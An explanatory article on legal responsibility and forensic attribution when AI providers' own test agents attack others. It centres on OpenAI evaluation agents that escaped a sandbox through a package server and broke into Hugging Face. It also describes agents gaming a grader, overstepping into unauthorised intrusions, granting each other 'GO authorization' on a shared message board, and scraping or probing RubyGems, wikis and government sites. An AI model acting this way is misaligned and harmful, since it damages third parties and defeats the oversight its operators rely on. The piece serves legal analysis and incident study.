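# Who is responsible when an AI provider's own hosted agents attack others, and how such attacks are traced when no user can be identified

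## Background: hosted agents, accounts and legal responsibility

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that let it run programs, open web pages and send requests to other computers. A hosted agent runs on computers that the model's developer, called the provider, owns or rents. Most hosted agents work for people or firms outside the company, who sign in through a customer account, the registered identity under which they use the model.

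In 2026, AI providers' hosted agents broke into other organisations' computer systems during training or tests that the providers had started themselves, with no customer involved. Investigators of a break-in normally look for a person with a motive, and hacking law developed with such a person in mind. In these cases, the evidence can lead to a company whose staff did not want the break-in and did not know about it at first. Who is responsible for the damage then depends on facts found mostly in the provider's own records, and on legal rules much older than the technology.

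### The parties behind an agent

The word "agent" is used for many products, including some that are little more than chatbots. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents and defines the term more strictly. To be included, a product had to work with little human oversight, break a broad goal into steps, make changes on a computer as well as talk, and handle loose instructions. In practice, it had to be able to take at least three tool actions in a row without step-by-step guidance.

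The simplest arrangement has two parties. A person asks OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent to fill in a form, and the agent does so on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. Business software adds more parties. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets customers assemble agents from templates and runs those agents on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product, in which HubSpot cannot foresee every use customers will make of an agent and customers cannot inspect the model. If such an agent did damage, the employee who started it, the employer, HubSpot and OpenAI would all have contributed in some way.

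The agents may also run on machines rented from a cloud host. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, a guide for lawyers, lists compute providers and hosting suppliers separately from the developers of models and applications. The distinction matters to a victim because an internet address in a server log may lead first to the cloud host, which may know who rents the machine but not what ran on it.

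Outside evaluators test other companies' models. Irregular, a private testing firm, builds mock networks on which AI companies' models can practise hacking. Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, reported that some of those networks were connected to the real internet that summer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body that also evaluates models, disclosed in August 2026 that an agent in one of its tests had tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, recounted that the agent created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving the code. In such a test, one company may have built the model while another organisation designed and ran the task.

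Any or all of these parties might be liable for the same harm. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, worked through a similar chain for a medical diagnosis system in *AI and the Law* (2025). It found that the hospital at the end of the chain probably owes the patient a duty of care, but that the duties of the companies further up are currently unclear.

### Why providers run agents with no customer

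An own run is an agent run that the provider's staff or automated systems start for the company's own purposes. Outsiders know little about these runs. Staufer and colleagues left company-internal systems out of their index because they could document only what the public can use.

Training is one reason providers run agents of their own. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. An agent's attempts involve actually running programs and editing files, so providers put each attempt in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching outside systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began training runs in May and June 2026 for several research models that it never intended to release, so no customer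 could have directed what those models did.

The other reason is testing. OpenAI runs hacking evaluations to learn what its models can do and decide which safeguards a product will need. These tests have to happen before customers get the model, so a company's most capable agents may well have no customers.

These tests often run with reduced safeguards. A public product has classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous activity, and its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests. With these safeguards in place, the results of a hacking test are hard to interpret, because a model that refuses scores zero, just like a model that lacks the skill. OpenAI (2026) therefore left its production classifiers off and reduced the models' refusals to estimate their maximum ability. That estimate is useful for safety because thieves who stole the model, or users who found a way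 past its filters, could use abilities that the safeguards normally restrict.

During such a test, however, the provider is running an agent that is trying to hack things and is less restrained than any product, and only the sandbox and the people watching it protect everyone else. In July 2026 that protection failed during one of OpenAI's tests, and agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger protections and closer monitoring during tests.

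### A customer's attack, the provider's own run, or nobody knows

Sometimes a customer directs the attack. The customer is then the wrongdoer, and the agent is the tool. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026), for example, mentions a hacker who aimed AI agents at South Korean banks. At other times the attack comes from a run by the provider itself, as at Hugging Face. For a while, possibly a long one, nobody outside the provider, and perhaps nobody inside it, can tell which of these happened. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face could at first report only that an autonomous agent had got in and that the model behind it was unknown.

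Some cases are hard to classify, such as the WorkOS breach in the Bot Mutiny headline. WorkOS, which sells infrastructure to software developers, noticed on 30 October 2026 that something was pulling customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool. It disclosed the breach on 2 November but could not explain it until 6 November, after a security researcher came forward to say that an agent they were testing had left its sandbox. The researcher was a user who had started the run but had not directed the attack. Legally, the researcher is closer to a provider whose test goes wrong than to the hacker in Korea, despite not working for an AI company.

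English law already treats the misuse of an AI by a bad actor differently from an AI's autonomous acts. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on civil liability for AI harms. It does not bind courts, though lawyers expect it to influence them. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the statement on both situations. A developer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. Where the AI acts autonomously, the panel thought it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

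In an own run, the developer and the deployer are the same company, so the provider cannot blame anyone further down the chain. A victim who cannot tell a customer's attack from an own run therefore does not know which of two nearly opposite presumptions applies. The provider usually holds the evidence of which it was, and has an interest in the answer.

### Whose machine, whose run, whose act

Finding who was behind an attack involves three kinds of attribution, and establishing one does not guarantee the next. Provider attribution identifies the company whose systems the agent ran on. Run attribution identifies the account, employee, test or automated process that started the run. Legal attribution treats the attack, in law, as the act of a particular person or company.

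In a hypothetical case, the customer database of Marlow, a dental supply wholesaler, is copied over a weekend. Marlow's logs show the internet addresses the traffic came from. A cloud host confirms that it rents the machines at those addresses to an AI company called Orrin, and on Tuesday Orrin admits that the traffic was its own. Identifying the company in this way is called provider attribution, and here it took two days. But Orrin had forty thousand agents running that weekend, all reaching the internet through the same few machines, and it kept no record linking outgoing connections to particular agents. Marlow therefore still doesn't know whether the agent was working for Orrin or for one of its customers, and so which of them to accuse.

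In a variation of this case, Orrin has better records. It finds the transcript (the stored record of the agent's actions and written reasoning), which comes from a nightly hacking test. A scheduling program started the run. An engineer who has since left set up the schedule in March, a contractor wrote the tasks, and no one told the agent to access Marlow's systems. Everyone can now agree on what happened, minute by minute, but it remains open whether the intrusion was legally the act of the engineer, the contractor, Orrin or nobody. Even if a court attributes it to Orrin, Marlow can still lose, because it may also have to prove something such as carelessness.

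*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls the last of these problems the "legal attribution gap". Under its approach, the first question about any act of an AI agent is which legal person the agent acts for. The next questions are whether that person had the authority and capacity to do the act, and what rights and obligations follow from it. The paper seeks answers at the speed at which agents work, which makes sense for agents that trade with each other all day. Speed matters less after a break-in, because a court can wait a year for an answer as long as the records that support it survive.

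### Crimes, civil wrongs and states of mind

A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes, and a conviction can bring a fine or prison. A civil wrong, or tort, is a wrong against a particular person or company, who can sue, usually for money. One break-in can be both. According to the Law Commission, a crime must be proved beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claim must be proved on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. American courts use much the same standards.

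Most crimes also require a guilty state of mind. A person acts with intent when they mean to do the act or bring about the result, and the main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes intentional access. Recklessness is less serious than intent and means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. Negligence is failing to take reasonable care, even without being aware of the risk. If Orrin's managers had read a warning that the sandbox leaked and run the test anyway, that could be recklessness. If they had never thought to check, it would more likely be negligence, which normally leads to a civil claim rather than a prosecution. To win that claim, Marlow would have to show that Orrin owed it a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

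Companies complicate this because they have no minds of their own. Under English criminal law, as the Law Commission explains, a company is generally guilty only if the law can attribute to it a human being's acts and state of mind, or if a special rule makes it answer for a crime by a person associated with it. The Commission gives the example of a firm that lets an AI system handle all its letters to investors. The system learns that false statements sell better and starts making them, but nobody at the firm reads the letters. It would be hard to show that the firm knew of the false statements, and recklessness would require proof that it was aware of the risk and that running it was unreasonable. If neither can be proved, there is no crime, even though investors have handed over money because of lies. The same difficulty arises with a hacking test, except that a provider that set an agent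 to practise hacking could hardly deny having considered the possibility of hacking.

Two further doctrines can make defendants liable even if they did nothing wrong themselves. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong that someone else committed, typically an employer for an employee's wrong. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove intent or carelessness, only that the harm came about in the way the rule covers. The best-known example is liability for defective products, which European countries introduced from the 1980s, partly because injured buyers rarely dealt with the manufacturer.

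### Why nobody can sue the agent

Only a legal person, meaning one the law recognises as able to hold rights and bear obligations, can be a defendant. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* lists owning property and suing or being sued among the rights, and paying taxes and answering for negligence among the obligations. Legal persons include companies as well as humans. No AI system has that status in England, so the Law Commission concludes that a court can neither try one nor hear a claim against one. A prosecutor or claimant must therefore identify a human or a company to proceed against.

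O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the law imposes duties only on persons, so an AI agent currently has none. If the agent has no duties, it cannot breach one, and there is no wrong for which the company could be held liable as an employer would be. Under English law too, no one can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports, though Orrin could still be vicariously liable for its engineer if the engineer was careless. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because a legal agent agrees to act for another and a model cannot agree to anything. It predicts that courts will probably treat the system as the instrument of whoever deployed it, which is a more direct route to holding the company liable.

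O'Keefe would change the law to give AI agents legal duties of their own, without necessarily giving them rights. He mainly argues that the alternative, asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, will stop making sense once agents do things no human could, such as copying themselves and delegating work to the copies. He may be right, but a duty on the agent would not by itself compensate Marlow, because the agent owns nothing and the money would have to come from Orrin anyway. Gervais and Nay, whose paper the law firm Jones Walker has summarised, think the question of legal status can wait. They say attribution "can operate without status", meaning that the law can assign an AI system's conduct to a developer, deployer or user without treating the system as a legal person.

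The Law Commission calls legal personality for AI a potentially radical option and doubts that current systems are advanced enough to warrant it. It takes the risk of "liability gaps", harms for which no person or company is liable, more seriously, but notes that the law already holds no one liable for some harms caused by humans. California's AB 316 addresses one possible source of such gaps by barring defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though claimants must still prove the rest of their case.

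## The Hugging Face intrusion: from unknown attacker to OpenAI's own test

The attack on Hugging Face left an unusually full public record for a 2026 attack by a provider's own agents. Hugging Face published a disclosure the week the attack was discovered and a technical timeline later in July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day, written by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, two outside groups that study risks from advanced AI. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 agent transcripts. The accounts agree on most of what the agents did, but they leave some doubt about why the agents did it and how OpenAI found out.

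### A test that many agents could not pass

On 7 July 2026 (all times here are in UTC), OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations, some of which it had paused after agents in earlier runs misused an internal server until it broke down. The main evaluation, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness. The agent has to exploit the weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers.

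OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. However, the agents could install software packages through a shared internal server, and they used this server to reach the internet. According to the event table in its technical report, OpenAI recorded the first successful connection to a public website just after midnight on 8 July. That evening an agent discovered that it could also leave messages on the server for other agents, and it asked for help with its task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

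The agent needed help because the weakness it had to use could not produce the flag, which made its task impossible. Many other agents were stuck too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. That would have been enough for a perfect score, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained the flags. But some agents had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check this. The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool the grader, and the search led them to Hugging Face.

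Early accounts gave a simpler motive, which was that the agents wanted the test's solutions. OpenAI said this in its first statement, and Hugging Face inferred it from its own evidence, in the timeline that Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' messages and written reasoning, concluded that clues about the grader mattered more to the agents than answers. Their account is probably more accurate, since many of the agents had already decided that their tasks had no solution to steal.

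### The break-in and what the agents took

On the morning of 9 July, agents took over an application that someone had left open to the internet on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The application ran CyberGym, a related hacking test, and gave the agents a machine outside OpenAI from which they could work more freely.

The next day an agent found access tokens belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. A token works like a password, and these allowed anyone who held them to upload material. Some agents also applied for access to restricted datasets in the ordinary way, and a few applications succeeded, presumably because the owners did not know who was asking. Other attempts failed because Hugging Face rejected traffic from an OpenAI server as bot traffic.

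Agents first got into Hugging Face's own systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. They had uploaded a dataset that caused one of the company's servers to return internal data, including credentials. By 16:07 they were running commands on a server that supports the live service. As word spread on the message board, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

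At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some external process killed them, but could not find out which. The remaining agents carried on until 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out and contacted Modal to close off the outside machine.

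By then, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and taken full control of at least one. They had administrator access to a cluster, a group of servers managed together. According to OpenAI, they downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging system, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. One agent altered a private code repository, but the change never reached the software Hugging Face runs.

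Customers were less affected. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. However, agents copied parts of the private test material into public datasets, encrypting at least one file first. They also downloaded a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file into OpenAI's own research environment.

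Published figures for the length of the attack range from hours to a week, mostly because they measure different things.

| Stated length | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Under 13 hours | From running code on one Hugging Face server to high-level control across several clusters, according to OpenAI |
| About two and a half days | Time inside Hugging Face's systems, 11 to 13 July |
| About four and a half days | All the attacker's actions that Hugging Face recovered, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July |
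| About a week | How long the attacker remained unidentified |

The second figure comes from Hugging Face and fits the two companies' combined timelines. Nearly 58 hours passed between the first leak of internal data in OpenAI's event table and the last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction. The third figure includes the preparations on the Modal machine. The period it covers begins six hours before OpenAI's first record of agents running code there, perhaps because Hugging Face also counted the agents' ordinary submissions to the CyberGym application. The last figure comes from Reuters, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*.

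### What Hugging Face could learn on its own

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through an AI system that sorts its security alerts. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and said the company did not know which model was behind it.

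By then, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell how the attacker got in, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. Commercial AI models refused to help analyse the log because it was full of attack code, so the company used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. While shutting the agents out, it had also recovered some of their logs from the Modal machine, which it matched with its own platform's records.

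None of these leads identified the attacker, and each would have taken an investigator to a bystander. The tokens belonged to ordinary users who had accidentally exposed them. The outside machine belonged to a Modal customer, and much of the other traffic passed through web tools that anyone can use.

Hugging Face guessed that the model might have been either a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both guesses imply a hostile user. The disclosure did not mention the possibility that a provider had reduced its own model's refusals for a test.

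Hugging Face also could not tell how many agents had attacked it. Its disclosure mentions a "swarm" of short-lived sandboxes, while its later timeline refers to "the agent" in the singular. The figure of 700 agents depends on OpenAI's message board and transcripts, which no victim could have seen.

### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts this contact on the 16th, but OpenAI's technical report gives the 17th.) OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone at the company yet suspected its own agents.

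An alert two days later started the investigation that would connect them. At 12:03 on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving accounts on the internal package server. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and that day they gained administrator access to one of its clusters. OpenAI says this activity was separate from the chain of events at Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. By its later account, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack while investigating the attack on its own systems. Its first public statement had said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is accurate for the 19 July alert but could easily be read to mean that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face.

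On 20 July OpenAI's staff reviewed files that the agents had stored on an outside service, which the technical report calls Organization 1, and found credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It also reported that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. These matches indicated that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

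In a competing version, Hugging Face told OpenAI. California's attorney general reportedly takes that view in the lawsuit the state filed against OpenAI in November. The two versions may differ less than they seem to. OpenAI raised the alarm about its own systems and made the call on 20 July, but Hugging Face supplied the facts needed to confirm the link. The details of this exchange come from OpenAI, which had an interest in having found the problem itself. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. Wijk and colleagues could not check this part of the story because OpenAI had limited their investigation to the period ending 13 July.

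It is also unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the name of OpenAI's server. If it noticed the name before 16 July, it had a lead to OpenAI while publicly describing the attacker as unknown. But that lead would have been inconclusive, because the name could also have meant that OpenAI was another victim of the same attacker. This was partly true, since the agents had broken into that server too.

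Hugging Face therefore did not know who had attacked it for a week after it shut the agents out. The public found out on 21 July, when OpenAI admitted its role, five days after the intrusion was disclosed. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models."

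In its admission, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it clarified that the second was its internal research model, not an upcoming product. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had yet given the exact date of the attack.

### Accounts on four other services

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face during the incident. One account served as a relay and staging point, and another stored data. The agents only read the contents of the other two and did not use them against Hugging Face. OpenAI added that agents in other evaluations had entered "a few" more accounts. OpenAI did not name the services in the update, but its descriptions of the first two accounts match the CyberGym application on Modal and the Organization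 1 account in the later technical report.

Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the company's platform "was not compromised in any way". He said the customer had left an access point exposed that let anyone on the internet run code there. OpenAI agrees that Modal's platform was not compromised, but adds in its report that the agents also exploited the application to gain full control of the customer's container, the isolated environment where the application ran. The customer may therefore have been careless, but it was also a victim. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of one user's account from 9 to 13 July.

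The agents also sent traffic through text-sharing sites, screenshot services and similar public tools. OpenAI says the agents did not break into any of these. ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved, since OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure.

### What the agents wrote about permission

OpenAI instructed the agents to use only the weakness specified in each task and warned them that any other approach would fail. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and many of them acknowledged this in their written reasoning. In one transcript published by OpenAI, an agent described its actions as "attacking third-party HF using leaked token" and called them "arguably unauthorized". It then noted that the goal was still to find a solution.

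Another agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued, writing that "GO authorization" had arrived. Wijk and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent holding credentials for a cloud service reasoned that it was free to try them because no one on the board had forbidden it. In both cases the agents looked to each other for permission that only Hugging Face or the account owners could have given.

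Some agents refused. One saw that others on the board were breaking into Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." A few went further and took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to be useful to the whole group and because they tended to help their peers.

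These quotations are better evidence that doubts occurred than of how common they were. OpenAI chose the examples it published and could redact the outside report. Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read, so they relied on AI agents to search it, which they describe as often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though the falsifications were tests of a way to deceive the grader and did not alter the written reasoning.

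If a human intruder had written "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on, the note would have been good evidence of a guilty mind for a prosecutor. OpenAI's automated monitors of agents' written reasoning were not running on this evaluation, so the written doubts triggered no alert during the attack.

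## Tracing an agent to its provider from outside evidence

OpenAI's records eventually established who had attacked Hugging Face. In several other incidents from the spring and summer of 2026, outsiders were the first to link the agents to OpenAI. They relied only on what the agents had left on public websites, without transcripts or access to the company's systems. In one case, nobody made the connection for four months.

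### An attack on RubyGems with no suspect

On 11 May 2026, someone began flooding RubyGems, a public registry where Ruby programmers share packages of code. RubyGems closed new registrations the next day and reopened them on 16 May. A member of its security team called the flood a "major malicious attack".

Socket, a firm that scans shared code for malware, examined some of the packages and named the campaign GemStuffer. *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government* (Edwards, 2026) described scripts that copied pages from the websites of the London councils of Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark and published the copies as new packages. The pages held meeting calendars and agendas that were already public. Edwards did not identify a suspect or a convincing motive. He suggested that the campaign might have been spam, a trial of a self-spreading program,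 a scraper that used the registry for storage, or a deliberate test of how easily people can abuse such registries.

Edwards came close with the scraper guess, but he wrote as if a person were behind the activity. He saw "confident, experienced Ruby authorship" in one careful line of code, and he read the use of three access keys as a strategy to keep working if one was lost. AI agents could have produced both traces without any strategy, since coding models write careful Ruby by default and agents working separately might each have obtained a key.

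### Eighteen thousand posts on a German wiki

The first real lead came from another site. After the Hugging Face attack became public, four researchers searched the open web for other AI agents. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that they asked the AI model Kimi K3 what kinds of site might let a visitor with read-only access leave text behind. It listed forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked for examples, it named a wiki program more than twenty years old.

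DSE wiki, a German-language site that had received 20 edits in a decade, appears to run on software of that family. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by AI agents there and on related sites. The agents were working on timed web research, usually a series of five questions, and used the wiki to swap answers. They first managed to post there on 24 May. A human moderator deleted some of the posts on 2 June, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. The researchers could still read deleted pages because the wiki keeps a copy of every edit longer than 64 characters.

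In their posts, the agents said they were OpenAI's. This is weak evidence on its own, because anyone can claim to be from a company, and some of these agents had also posed as the wiki's moderators.

The wiki's visitor log provided stronger evidence, because the site publishes its users' IP addresses. Addresses related to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, and 33 appeared on 26 June. The agents had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June and returned only briefly on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had discovered the message board and shut the agents down.

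Such visits can have other causes. A security team may study someone else's agents, an employee may follow a link, or a web crawler may read the page. But the wiki was obscure and nobody had written publicly about the agents yet, so idle curiosity is an unlikely explanation for visits from 33 addresses in one day. The timing of the stop also suggests that the visitors had some control over the agents. This fits less well with OpenAI's later timeline, in which staff traced a security alert to evaluations on 27 June and decided that the run could continue. If OpenAI did stop the wiki agents, it evidently left some other activity running.

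The researchers published their findings on 4 September. That day, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson would not say whether the agents were the company's and complained that OpenAI had not had a chance to review the findings. OpenAI then confirmed on X that the agents were its own. The post's ID encodes the time of posting, which was early morning on 5 September UTC.

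The confirmation gave other investigators a large sample of text that certainly came from OpenAI's agents, which they had lacked. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described how volunteers had already begun finding more sites within hours of the report. According to Reuters, they looked for identical strings of data, recurring usernames, and posts about the same obscure questions, such as cancer prevalence in Iowa. Their counts differed, and Reuters could not check every site, but everyone it spoke to put the number above ten.

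An identical string is strong evidence if a site recorded it in May or June, when almost nobody but the agents had access to it. It is much weaker evidence in a post made after 4 September, because by then the researchers had put the whole collection online, where anyone could copy it.

### How researchers tied RubyGems to OpenAI

One of the volunteers, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, noticed that AI agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems as well. On 11 September, three of the four wiki researchers published an analysis of the packages, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026). They worked from the public packages and from conversations with staff at RubyGems and RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages.

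Hundreds of package names contained the letters "oai". Fifteen packages listed "oai" as their author, and another gave a contact address beginning "openaixyz". Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, rated the samples it was given as entirely AI-generated. Kitts and colleagues acknowledge that this result points to AI agents in general and not to OpenAI's.

Someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have forged the names, or a customer's agent could have chosen them because it had information about which company made its model. Forgery seems unlikely because someone who plants a false name usually wants people to find it, and these names attracted little attention for months. OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in shared code, lists one of the packages, "oaifetchgemugkejy", as malicious from 7 July, two months before Kitts and colleagues explained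 the package's origin.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, was more convinced by the packages' resemblance to the wiki agents, which OpenAI had by then admitted were its own. The packages collected the same sort of material by similar means, and a comment in one described it as a "malicious crawler" for Southwark council documents from January 2026. This argument depends on OpenAI's admission. A week earlier, the resemblance would have linked two unknown groups of agents to each other, but neither firmly to OpenAI.

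OpenAI did not contest the link. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents* that OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal the agents had turned RubyGems into a makeshift browser to collect public data because they were not supposed to have web access. Edwards had been puzzled that the agents went to so much trouble over council agendas, and this explains why they did.

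The agents also tried at least six times to exploit a previously unknown flaw in RubyGems that could have exposed other users' access keys, which was more serious than the scraping. RubyGems found no evidence that anyone had ever exploited the flaw, but Kitts and colleagues could not rule that out.

How many of Socket's packages came from OpenAI's agents is harder to pin down, because the published counts measure different things.

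| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 155 | Packages and versions that Socket tracked as GemStuffer on 13 May |
| More than 500 | Malicious packages that RubyGems had removed by 13 May |
| More than 2,000 | Packages that agents submitted on 11 and 12 May, according to Kitts and colleagues |
| 88 | Packages that agents uploaded later, on 26 and 27 May and 18 June |

Kitts and colleagues treat GemStuffer as the security companies' name for the whole incident. Edwards wrote more cautiously in May that GemStuffer appeared to overlap with a broader flood of spam packages. The details support at least a large overlap. The scripts that Edwards printed request council calendars for January 2026, the same month as in the "malicious crawler" comment, and Southwark is one of the three councils in his report. One of his packages is called "lambeth71b", while the September list includes names such as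 "oailamtest1". His list of traces to search for includes a folder apparently named after RubyDoc, the site that agents used for much of their scraping.

Socket therefore probably saw a small part of the agents' campaign, at most about 8% if each of its 155 items is one package out of 2,000. The two package names in the code that Edwards published don't contain "oai", so attributing those packages to OpenAI's agents depends on the council pages and the dates. Such matches can show that two reports describe the same incident, but they don't prove that OpenAI's agents uploaded every package in it.

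### Data USA, the Australian health site and New Mexico

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, found a third set of traces on urlquery.net, a free service that opens web addresses and publishes a security report on each. Agents had been using it to reach pages they could not open themselves. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) collected tens of thousands of these requests in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. They dated the activity back to at least 6 March, with weaker signs from November 2025. The most recent requests were from 16 September.

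In three cases, an agent failed to look something up on a website in the ordinary way and then probed the site for security flaws. The sites were the University of New Mexico's digital library (25 and 26 May), Data USA, which charts US public statistics (28 May), and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (20 and 21 June). None of the agents' tasks seemed to involve hacking.

Cable and colleagues attributed the Data USA and Australian attempts to the agents from the German wiki based on shared targets, tactics and timing. The wiki agents had created pages about Data USA questions, for example, and activity on urlquery.net collapsed on the same day as activity on the wiki. A simultaneous stop is better evidence than a simultaneous start, because many unrelated people may adopt a trick when they hear about it, but they would have few reasons to all abandon it at once. An outage or a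 new block at urlquery.net could have stopped everyone there, but it would not have stopped activity on the wiki.

They did not make the same direct link for New Mexico. The attempt there came only two or three days before the one on Data USA and used similar methods, but human hackers and automated scanners use the same types of probes every day. The public evidence makes OpenAI's agents a plausible suspect but doesn't establish that they were responsible.

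In the Australian case, the traces led to the right company but understated the damage. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any of the three attempts had succeeded, but warned that their records were incomplete. The same day, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI's agents had got into government websites. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* that the agents had downloaded unpublished health statistics but no patient data. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement and said the run was an internal evaluation with questions about Australia.

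A week later, Transluce reported that on 17 June agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, matched the requests to a question about school counselors and race-related bullying in four southern states. The question comes from DeepSearchQA, a set of test questions that Google published, so an investigator who traced the agents by their task alone might have suspected Google. However, more than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning "oai", and nearly all of those fit the DeepSearchQA question.

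Anyone can download a public benchmark, and other companies' models behave in much the same way when run on one. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists benchmark runs in which models from MiniMax, Zhipu (the GLM series) and xAI tried to get around registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency. It lists the model and operator as unknown in two other cases. At Library and Archives Canada, 13 of 899 requests carried attacks. The methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the attempt to OpenAI.

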